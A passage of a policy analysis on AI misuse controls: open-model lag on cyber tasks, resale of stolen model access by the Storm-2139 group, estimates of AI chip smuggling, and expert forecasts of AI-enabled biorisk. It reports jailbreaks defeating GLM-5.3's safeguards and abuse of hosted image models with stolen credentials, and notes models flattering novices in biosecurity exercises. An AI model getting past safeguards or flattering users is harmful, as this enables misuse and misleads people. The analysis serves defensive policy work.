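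The lag of open models shows no clear trend. On general ability, the gap has widened slightly from Epoch's average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. On cyber tasks, it has narrowed. UK AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and now reports 4 to 7 months. AISI's headline range leaves out DeepSeek V4-Pro's result on the network attack, where the model did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier.

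### Why the lag for an attacker may differ

Benchmarks may make open models look more dangerous than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Epoch AI also leaves out closed models without enough public results, which may include the best. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how the security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Having memorised the original code makes the planted flaws much easier to find, and an attacker targeting private software would not have that help.

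By other measures, the lag may be shorter than it looks. Kimi K3 got about as far on average in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.6, a model five months older. But UK AISI and CAISI report that it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, a little over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. An attacker can keep trying, and if the true success rate is 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. Each run cost UK AISI an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, 22 would cost about $1,000. Failed attempts on a real network might alert its defenders, but a criminal can spread attempts over many victims.

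Some attacks don't need a frontier model. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) finds that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. Closed models' lead of several months makes no difference for this kind of attack.

The software a model runs in also matters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports a November 2026 test by the security firm A Security, which ran seven models inside its own attack system. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, found 93% of the planted flaws, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. The test shows that a cheap open model with good tools can sometimes beat expensive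 closed ones, but it doesn't establish that open models are ahead overall, because it included no Claude model and measured only one kind of work.

These comparisons also measure capability without accounting for whether a model will comply with a misuser's requests. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against guarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other evaluators found GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 similarly unguarded. If a hosted model reliably refuses someone, the best open model is already the most useful one available to that person, however far behind it is.

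### How fast the cost of catching up falls

If the cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls by a factor of r each year, it takes ln(100)/ln(r) years to fall from $100 million to $1 million. The last column of the table also accounts for cheaper hardware, assuming that a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Time, algorithms only | Time, with cheaper hardware |
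|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 6x | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 16x | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 60x | 1.1 years | 1.0 years |

The 3x rate is close to the historical evidence in Pilz and colleagues, while the higher rates are assumptions that show what faster progress would mean. According to one study they cite, the computing needed for a fixed level of image recognition fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7x a year. According to a later one, with data up to 2022, it halved every nine months, or 2.5x a year. For language models, Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the cost after two years, which works out at 3.2x a year, including savings from cheaper hardware.

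Estimates for newer models can be far higher because they depend on which models one compares. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and scored higher with about a sixth of the computing, which implies progress of at least 2.8x a year. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 came out three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and matched it with about an eighth of the computing, which implies nearly 4,000x a year.

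The 4,000x figure is unreliable as a rate of algorithmic progress. The computing figures are rough estimates, and Anthropic may have spent some of its computing on abilities that the index doesn't measure. DeepSeek may also have already had more efficient methods, in which case the comparison shows a difference between two companies rather than three months of progress. Distillation would distort such estimates further, because the copier's total leaves out the computing used to train the original model.

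An efficiency gain of 3x a year seems too low for companies following the leaders. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, yet China's best models are only about six and a half months behind. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing budget would need 2.5 years to reach the leader's present level if its efficiency improved 3x a year, one year at 16x and eight months at 60x. This check is rough, because national totals are a poor guide to the budget for a single model, but followers probably either improve much faster than 3x a year or save themselves work by learning from the leaders.

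### Targets with no end date

A target of keeping a capability out of public hands gets harder to meet each year, because more developers can reach it and any of them may publish it. Suppose three developers have the capability in the first year, the number doubles every year, and each has a 10% chance of publishing it each year. The chance that nobody has published it is 73% after one year, 39% after two, 11% after three and under 1% after four. Halving each developer's chance of publishing raises the four-year figure only to about 10%.

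Toner's objection that a government would have to watch more and more people applies here too. Bernardi and colleagues think rules based on relative performance, which apply to whoever is at the frontier, may remain feasible for longer. In the model by Pilz and colleagues, leaders keep reaching capabilities that others lack, so a leading developer could always have a near-zero target for misuse of its newest dangerous capabilities, though it would need to revise which capabilities the target covers as others caught up.

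Based on the measured lags, a cyber capability might stay on that list for four to seven months after a closed model first offers it. UK AISI cautions that its results cover only cyber capabilities, so the period for biology could be quite different. A developer need not switch off its safeguards when the period ends, but making them stricter after that would prevent little additional misuse, as in the displacement example. Defences elsewhere would need to be ready before the period ends.

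For some capabilities, defences will not be ready before open models catch up. Pilz and colleagues advise governments to watch for capabilities that heavily favour attackers and to prepare ways of restricting their spread in advance. If a vaccine takes a year to develop and open models are six months behind the leading model, they will have the capability six months before the vaccine is ready. To prevent that, a government would have to slow the developers who are catching up as well as guard the leading model.

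## Illicit trade: stolen accounts, resold access and smuggled chips

Slowing the developers who are catching up depends largely on controlling chips, and keeping attackers off a hosted model depends on controlling accounts. But people can buy stolen accounts to use a hosted model under someone else's name, or smuggled chips to train or run a model that no outside company can switch off. Nobody has a full record of either trade, so any target for reducing them has to start from an estimate.

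### Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia for abusing hosted AI models, including OpenAI models that it sells through its Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the group, which the company calls Storm-2139, into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted them and supplied them to customers, often at several price levels; and users, who generated images with them. The group got in with credentials that legitimate customers had left exposed in public sources, altered what the services would do, and resold the access with instructions. Many users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

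The lawsuit produced much of the information about who was involved. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and unsealed the filings in January 2025. In channels that Microsoft was monitoring, members began guessing who the defendants were and blaming one another. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others, and some people in the channels posted the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft then amended its complaint to name four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It was preparing referrals to police in several countries.

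The seizure interrupted the business, but Microsoft's claim of a powerful deterrent effect is harder to assess. Alarm among members does not show that their customers stopped. A count of stolen credentials in use before the seizure and six months afterwards would be better evidence. According to an unverified tip in one of the emails, a single service had more than 3,500 users. If that figure is roughly right, closing one provider can cut off thousands of people, who are then a ready market for the next provider.

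Storm-2139's customers paid for stolen access even though anyone could already download an image model and run it without safeguards. That alternative was apparently worse or less convenient for them. In the displacement formula from the first section, q was below 1, so blocking them on the hosted service probably did some good.

Revoking stolen credentials faster reduces the number in use. If thieves obtain 10 working credentials a day and each lasts 30 days before someone revokes it, about 300 are in use at any time. If the developer finds and revokes each one in three days, only about 30 are in use, even though the thieves steal as many as before. A developer cannot promise that customers will never expose a password, but it could set a target for how long a stolen credential stays usable and measure this for the thefts it discovers.

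### Resale where developers do not sell

Other resellers open accounts themselves and sell access in countries where the developer offers no service. The most detailed evidence from 2026 is in two Anthropic reports described earlier. One covers the resellers behind the alleged distillation campaigns, and the other covers the covert platform for life scientists, whose operator returned within days of the bans. Microsoft's court order went further than those bans because it took away the group's website as well as its accounts.

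Many customers of such resellers presumably just want a good model that they cannot buy openly, so the size of this market is a poor guide to the amount of misuse. Their ordinary requests still make the dangerous ones harder to detect. Resale also undermines any limit a developer sets per attacker. If a reseller spreads one person's 100 harmful requests evenly over 50 accounts, each account shows only two, and a rule that bans an account after its third harmful request bans none of them.

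### What a smuggled chip adds

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, calls for governments to know reliably where advanced chips are. But running a published model takes only a few of them. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, estimates that the eight Nvidia B300 chips needed to run Kimi K3 cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent.

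A well-funded criminal group can afford the chips needed to run a published model, and in most countries it can rent them legally. Export controls therefore do little to stop such a group from running one. They have more effect on how soon Chinese developers, most of whom publish their weights, can train the next model.

### How many chips reached China

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, which guessed in October 2023 that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or plausibly the low thousands. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that the number for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the computing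 power for training that China acquired that year, though the share could have been from 1% to 40%.

News reports account for much of the increase. Journalists had found brokers handling orders such as one for 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips at $120 million. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for controlled servers and 75 for single cards. The listings that stated a stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If every listing matched those averages, the total stock would be roughly 100,000 chips. But few sellers gave figures, some listings were probably fake, and the largest deals would never appear on a public website.

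The estimate itself combines two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers in other countries and ship them on. In the other, cloud companies that serve as fronts order large quantities directly and re-export part of them. For the shell companies, the calculation is

chips a year = vendors × chips per vendor per month × 12

Grunewald and Fist assume there are 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from ranges like these to produce a spread of possible totals.

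In a rough reconstruction of this part of the model, nearly all the uncertainty comes from how much each vendor sells. The midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month per vendor, which gives nearly 120,000 chips a year. If both quantities follow bell curves on that scale, with 90% of the probability inside the range for vendors and 95% inside the range for sales, there is a 90% chance that the total is between about 19,000 and 750,000. Knowing the exact number of vendors would narrow this only to between 21,000 and 650,000. Researchers would therefore learn more from the accounts of a few large vendors than from a longer list of names.

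Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the trade for 2024 and 2025 together and measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

| Method | What it starts from | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Alleged cases of chips leaving lawful supply chains, adjusted for false claims and undetected trade | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
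| Resale | Number of vendors in China and how much each sells | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | A weighted average of both | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is about a third of China's AI computing power. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median is 169,000 chips, fairly close to the CNAS figure. This agreement is less reassuring because the resale method borrows from the CNAS model and both methods draw on the same newspaper investigations. Five of the alleged cases appear in both methods. Averaging the two methods narrows the combined range, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent.

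If ending the trade left Chinese developers with a third less computing power, and their efficiency improved threefold each year, they would make up the loss in ln(1.5)/ln(3) years, or about four and a half months. If efficiency improved sixteenfold each year, which better fits the recent record of followers, they would need less than two months. This estimate treats national computing power as one developer's budget, and companies could protect training by serving fewer customers. Still, a delay of a month or two would be substantial compared with the four to seven months by which open models trail on cyber tasks.

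### Prosecutions and the official position

By late 2026, prosecutors had brought several large cases. The table gives their allegations, which courts have mostly not yet tested.

| Where and when | Who | Alleged trade |
|---|---|---|
| United States, March 2026 | Three people linked to the server maker Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a front company |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | Nine people, including an Nvidia manager | 130 B300 servers |
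| United States, October 2026 | The owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian company | More than $300 million of servers |

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China, according to Epoch AI's reading of the indictment, although they also say that most of what the front company ordered went there. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) is less careful and describes the whole $2.5 billion in the case as smuggled to China. A Super Micro co-founder pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The Taiwanese case is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

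The sales described in the Earthmade charges can be compared with the estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) mentions an order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. At that price and eight chips per server, $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips, or 6% of the CNAS median for 2024. The real share is uncertain because some servers held older chips and the sales were not all in one year. Epoch AI's April 2026 list of cases does not include Earthmade, so part of the trade from 2023 and 2024 was still becoming public more than a year later.

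The US government appears to have published no estimate of total chip smuggling. It has stated its position in individual cases, where prosecutors call the trade a threat to national security and promise to pursue it aggressively. Grunewald and Fist wrote in 2025 that BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, lacked a clear picture of the trade's scale. In 2024 BIS had about $55 million for all its export enforcement, less than the estimated profits from three reported smuggling cases. The Trump administration has also relaxed some of the controls, so smuggling could fall simply because more of the trade is legal.

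### Estimating a hidden trade

Detected trade equals total trade multiplied by the share investigators find, so fewer detected cases can mean less smuggling, better hiding or fewer investigators. If investigators find 20% of 100,000 smuggled chips one year and 10% of 150,000 the next, detected smuggling falls from 20,000 chips to 15,000 while the real trade grows by half.

Figures for the latest years understate smuggling because cases take time to reach court. Investigators who catch a regular smuggler can often uncover earlier shipments too, so the count for a given year keeps rising. Because these earlier shipments are detected only after they have got through, a high detection rate does not mean that officials stop many chips at the border.

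Epoch AI estimates that investigators and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of chip smuggling. The alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If all the allegations were true, a 10% detection rate would imply a total of about 3 million, and an 80% rate about 375,000. Epoch AI's central figure of about 25% comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those comparisons are reasonable, but server smugglers may be easier or harder to catch than tax cheats, and simulation cannot determine which.

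The usual remedies are to use several independent methods, publish ranges and make test purchases. CNAS and Epoch AI both publish ranges, and Epoch AI uses two partly independent methods. Neither estimate uses test purchases, although the Wall Street Journal contacted 25 of the more than 70 sellers it had counted. If researchers ordered from 20 randomly chosen listings and received genuine chips from 12, they could say with 95% confidence that between 36% and 81% of listings were real. They could use that range to correct the count of listings, but the purchases would miss large private deals. Buying even one card from each listing would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and, without official permission, could break export law. Researchers in China would also risk trouble with the security services.

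Test purchases work better for resold accounts. A developer can buy access from a reseller, send a harmless request with unusual wording and find which account it came from. Repeating this across many resellers would show how many accounts each one uses and how quickly they replace the accounts the developer closes.

### What each remedy can stop

| Remedy | What it can stop | What gets past it | Who bears the cost |
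|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking accounts | Further use of a known stolen or resold account | Replacement accounts | Customers whose accounts the developer closes by mistake |
| Identity checks | Buyers and resellers without a convincing identity | Stolen accounts; approved customers who resell | All users, who must prove who they are |
| Chip location verification | Further sales to buyers whose chips go missing | Chips already in China; chips rented abroad | Chip makers and lawful foreign owners |
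| Investigating open-model use | Some offenders, usually after the fact | People running models on their own hardware | Companies that keep records; users whose records police examine |

Revoking access takes fewer resources than the other measures, but when thieves use a real customer's credentials, it can also shut down the customer's product. Developers can limit this disruption by replacing the credential instead of closing the account. They can also search public sources for exposed credentials to find them before thieves do.

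Identity checks would make resale more expensive, but they also burden honest users. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of a million lawful customers, 10,000 people lose access. Those who pass must trust the developer with documents that thieves would like to steal. A passport check also doesn't show who is using the account. The June order against Fable 5 exposed another limit. ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) recounts that Anthropic said it could not reliably verify nationality. Strict checks make most sense for the most dangerous capabilities, where fewer people need access and each approval matters more.

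Grunewald and Fist's main proposal for chips is software that lets an owner prove roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Smugglers can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but they cannot make the signal travel faster. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was in Kuala Lumpur, while a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply.

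Regular location checks would be harder to fool than inspections. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. In the $120 million order for H100s, the broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the chips until any inspection was over. Location checks would have exposed the scheme once the chips left Malaysia, unless someone had extracted the secret key that identifies each chip.

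A missing reply shows the seller and BIS which buyer to investigate and gives them grounds to refuse the next order, but it does not recover the chip. It also allows a measurable target, such as a maximum share of exported chips that fail to report each month. If 1% of a million chips failed to report, 10,000 would still be unaccounted for, some because of faults or because lawful owners keep their systems offline. Owners may worry that the software could expose their operations or introduce a security flaw, although Grunewald and Fist say that it would give the chip maker no access to other data. Bills introduced in Congress in May 2025 would have required such checks within six months.

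*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes certifying distributors and requiring approved shipping companies. These measures would help stop chips from disappearing on the way to a buyer, but they would burden small distributors most and do less to stop buyers from reselling chips later. Grunewald and Fist also propose paying informants a share of any penalties, though rewards attract false tips too. The emails to Microsoft's lawyers suggest that members of such networks will inform on each other even without payment.

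None of these measures affects an open model running on legally obtained chips. RUSI argues that Britain should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open models before serious criminals routinely use such models. Most of the criminal use documented so far has involved closed models. Running a large open model is expensive, so many people use one through a company that hosts it. That company, or one that rents out chips, may hold account and payment records that police could request. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware leaves no such records, so police would have to find the machine or trace the crime another way.

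Hosting companies could also screen requests. RUSI reviewed the public documentation of five prominent ones and found that none described a mandatory classifier on every request and answer. Legally requiring one would give governments some control over a route that is now barely controlled. It would mainly affect people who cannot afford their own hardware, and they could still look for a host in another country. Lawful users would lose some privacy. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), notes that professionals use open models to analyse sensitive data and run authorised security tests, which a classifier might block.

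Another objection to wider police powers is that they could undermine people's rights. The main British law on interception and access to communications data is the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016. The campaign group Privacy International argues in *Artifical Intelligence Agencies* that the Act has serious gaps that can undermine those rights. Its criticism concerns the intelligence agencies' own use of AI, but it is also a reason for caution about extending the Act to new kinds of record. In November 2026, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, defended the Act as a source of vital powers under independent oversight (*Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference*). A request for one suspect's records, approved by a judge, would fit that defence much better than an order for hosting companies to store everyone's prompts in case the police need them later.

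## Biological risk with and without access controls: an expert forecast

Controls on accounts, chips and weights matter only to the extent that they reduce harm, which is especially hard to measure in biology because attacks are so rare. A Georgetown researcher quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* counts fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history. The most direct comparison of controlled access with diffusion is therefore a forecast, published in 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Its survey asked how AI and various safeguards might change the risk of a deadly epidemic.

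### What the experts forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the views of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The institute asked each for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that probability would change if AI had certain abilities, and if governments and companies took certain precautions.

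| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both precautions | 0.4% |

One precaution is to require frontier models to have closed weights and jailbreak protection. The other is for major economies to require companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. The institute also asked about a milder case in which AI enables 10% of non-experts to make the virus, and the precautions again brought the forecast close to 0.3%. The generalists' answers about the effect of AI capabilities resembled the experts'.

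Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had done so by April 2025.

### How much of the added risk the precautions remove

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the yearly risk and the precautions take away 0.85. The share removed is

(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) = 89%

About a tenth of the added risk remains. The 1.5% and 0.4% in the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, belong to different scenarios, so using them to calculate a 92% reduction in added risk would be misleading. Both estimates of the reduction also compare medians, and the median expert's own estimate could differ.

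The precautions reduce total risk by only about two-thirds because they leave most of the original 0.3% in place. If each annual figure held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 12% with capable AI and no precautions, 4% with both precautions, and 3% without the added AI capability. A near-zero target is therefore conceivable for the risk that AI adds, but hardly for the total risk of human-caused epidemics.

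The 0.4% is for both precautions together. If only one is available, the remaining risk depends heavily on how much that one contributes. The next table shows three invented ways to divide the effect, assuming each precaution removes the same share of the added risk whether or not the other is in place.

| Which precaution does more | Added risk left by closed models alone | Added risk left by screening alone | Yearly risk with screening but no closed models |
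|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 15% | 70% | 0.97% |
| Neither | 32% | 32% | 0.61% |
| Screening | 70% | 15% | 0.44% |

### When strong models are public

The 0.4% forecast is for a world with closed models. Governments did not choose that world, and in 2026 anyone can download strong open models.

The forecast is still informative about capabilities that only hosted models have. As long as no open model can guide a novice through making a virus, the condition holds for that ability, whatever else open models can do. Nobody has published a good measurement of how far open models lag in biology. Filtering the training data of open models might lengthen the lag.

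The value of such a delay depends on whether DNA orders are screened. In the middle row of the table, keeping models closed cuts the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.61% if nobody screens orders, but only from 0.61% to 0.4% if everyone does. Controlled access therefore reduces the risk about three times as much without screening. Six months of it would prevent at least 320 expected deaths without screening and about 105 with it, counting each epidemic at the minimum of 100,000 deaths.

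Hosted access also leaves time for laboratory trials. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, published an essay arguing that a developer can release a closed model, wait for a trial and tighten the safeguards if the results are bad. A higher risk may be tolerable for a few months if misuse is unlikely.

### Screening DNA orders

Screening DNA orders works whether the buyer got advice from Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook, because the order looks the same to the company that fills it.

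*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes two checks that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to make. A company compares the sequence a customer has ordered with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens. If it finds a match, it checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. Many do, since researchers need such sequences for vaccines and diagnostic tests. The customer check resembles vetted access to a model, and its cost is a major reason many companies have not adopted it.

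For decades screening was largely voluntary, and the US government issued guidance only twice, ten years apart, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. President Biden's 2023 order on AI would have required federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. President Trump rescinded it before that requirement took effect. He ordered a replacement that would also cover privately funded work, but the deadline for writing the new rules passed. In February 2026, Transformer reported that US law still did not require anyone to screen, and that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had just introduced a bill to change that.

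*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that Britain, New Zealand and the EU have also put forward guidance or legislation. But guidance is not binding, and legislation is binding only once it is in force. There is no clear sign that the major economies had general screening requirements in force in late 2026, so the forecast's screening condition was probably not met either. Governments can still meet this condition, unlike the closed-model one.

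The best-known gap is uneven coverage. If companies that handle 90% of orders screen them, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 10% chance of avoiding the check, but one who looks for a supplier that doesn't screen will probably find it. This is another example of displacement, and it makes the last few companies matter far more than their share of the market. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, recommends screening all orders, including private-sector ones, and requiring companies to report customers who fail the legitimacy check. It also recommends a central system, because a company's own orders show only part of what a customer buys.

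Machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA are another gap. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* explains that the US government extended its recommendations to the makers of these machines in 2023. Databases of known pathogens are also of little help in identifying dangerous sequences unlike any they contain, and better AI design tools will probably make this worse. As with classifiers on hosted models, screening that catches known dangers may still miss new ones.

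### A model of lone attackers

A separate estimate builds the risk up from its parts. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by GovAI, considers attacks by one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation. He counts any resulting epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. For each group of people, the yearly probability is roughly

A × L × S × R × E

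A is the number of people in the group, L is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, and S is the share of those who would not be caught or stopped. R is the share who would try in a given year, and E is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20%. Arrows mark the inputs that change when AI can teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack.

| Input | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
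|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Not stopped (S) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(Righetti's summary table labels the third row as the share who would be caught, but his totals fit better if it is the share who would get through.)

For the PhDs without AI help, the product is 150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67 × 0.3/1,000,000 × 0.2, or about 0.12% a year. Adding the other groups gives 0.17% without the AI capabilities and 1.4% with them. Righetti also runs a simulation with a range for each input, which gives medians of 0.15% without the capabilities (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.0% with them (0.15% to 13%). Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1% without the capabilities and 0.6% with them.

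With the rounded inputs, PhDs account for about 70% of the risk without AI, but graduates in other sciences and engineering account for over 60% of it with AI. Nearly half of the increase depends on the assumption that AI doubles the share of less-trained people who try. If that share stayed the same, the total would rise to about 0.8% instead of 1.4%. No test of a model measures willingness to attack. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet attacks remain extremely rare, so lack of skill is clearly not the only thing that limits them.

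Righetti translates the increase into 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, a loss worth about $100 billion, which he thinks would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. This is a rare case of someone working out the harm limit behind a capability threshold. The threshold is also testable. It requires a trial to show that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and experts to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

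### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on the laboratory half of that threshold comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the non-profit Active Site. Its 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. A random half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without instruction on five tasks that stand in for the stages of making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was the share who completed the three core tasks.

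| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the cell culture result came close. Participants with AI started more tasks and got further through them. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

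The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. With so few successes, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks. The results are still evidence against a very large effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference on the main measure runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, which narrowly excludes the 10-point gain in Righetti's scenario.

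Real attackers might do better or worse than these novices. They would have to find their own materials and combine the steps, which the trial did not require. But they could work for longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### How all three can be sound

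The survey and Righetti's model estimate what would follow if AI gave many more people the skills to make a virus. The trial tested whether models did so in mid-2025, and found no sign of a change that large. The risk could therefore be 1% or more if AI spread those skills, but have been much lower at the time of the trial. Righetti leaves out states, larger groups and accidents but includes smaller epidemics, so his totals should not match the survey's exactly. The two sets of estimates are also not fully independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped to run his review survey.

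The experts forecast similar risks if AI matched virologists on a written test and if it enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. AI has matched virologists on the test, but the trial suggests that in mid-2025 it was nowhere near enabling half of non-experts to make the virus. The test was probably a poor guide to what novices can do in a laboratory, so o3's passing it is not enough reason to treat 1.5% as the present risk.

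A later survey supports this reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, about five times the actual share. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, although AI had matched the virologists months earlier. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without.

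Newer evidence is mixed. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, reports that novices with AI beat trained experts on several computer-based biosecurity tests and consistently outperformed people limited to internet search. Those tests involved no laboratory work, so they do not contradict the trial's main finding. Transformer describes exercises by Google and Anthropic with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, in which AI generally sped up experts but often confused novices with flattery, missing details and poor strategic judgement. The suspected misuse cases Anthropic disclosed in September also involved trained scientists. A target based on novices could therefore miss the people AI helps most.

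No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. The forecasters expected only 7% of an AI-assisted group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, but forecasters have often underestimated how quickly models improve. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million. METR recommends running one about every six months, which would be a small price for finding out whether the assumption behind a 1% yearly risk has come true.

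### How far to trust forecasts of rare events

The most basic objection is that nobody can check such forecasts against outcomes. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. Ten years without an epidemic would shift the odds towards the lower estimate by only 13%. It would take about 250 such years to favour that estimate by 20 to 1, and AI would have changed many times by then.

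Researchers can instead score forecasters on related questions whose answers become known, as Parry and colleagues did. The 15 people who best predicted the trial's results gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18% beforehand and 0.10% afterwards, compared with 0.3% and 0.2% for the whole group. This suggests the headline figures are somewhat too high, but 15 people is a small sample, and skill at predicting a trial may not carry over to predicting attacks.

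The panel may also be unrepresentative. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a forum post, objects that only 46 (3%) of the about 1,500 experts the institute invited to its 2025 survey finished it. The institute had warned them that it could take 5 to 15 hours, and people who already worry about engineered epidemics are presumably more willing to spend that long. The generalists, whom the institute invited for their forecasting records, gave similar answers on AI capabilities, which is somewhat reassuring. The later panel, with 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, also arrived at 0.3%.

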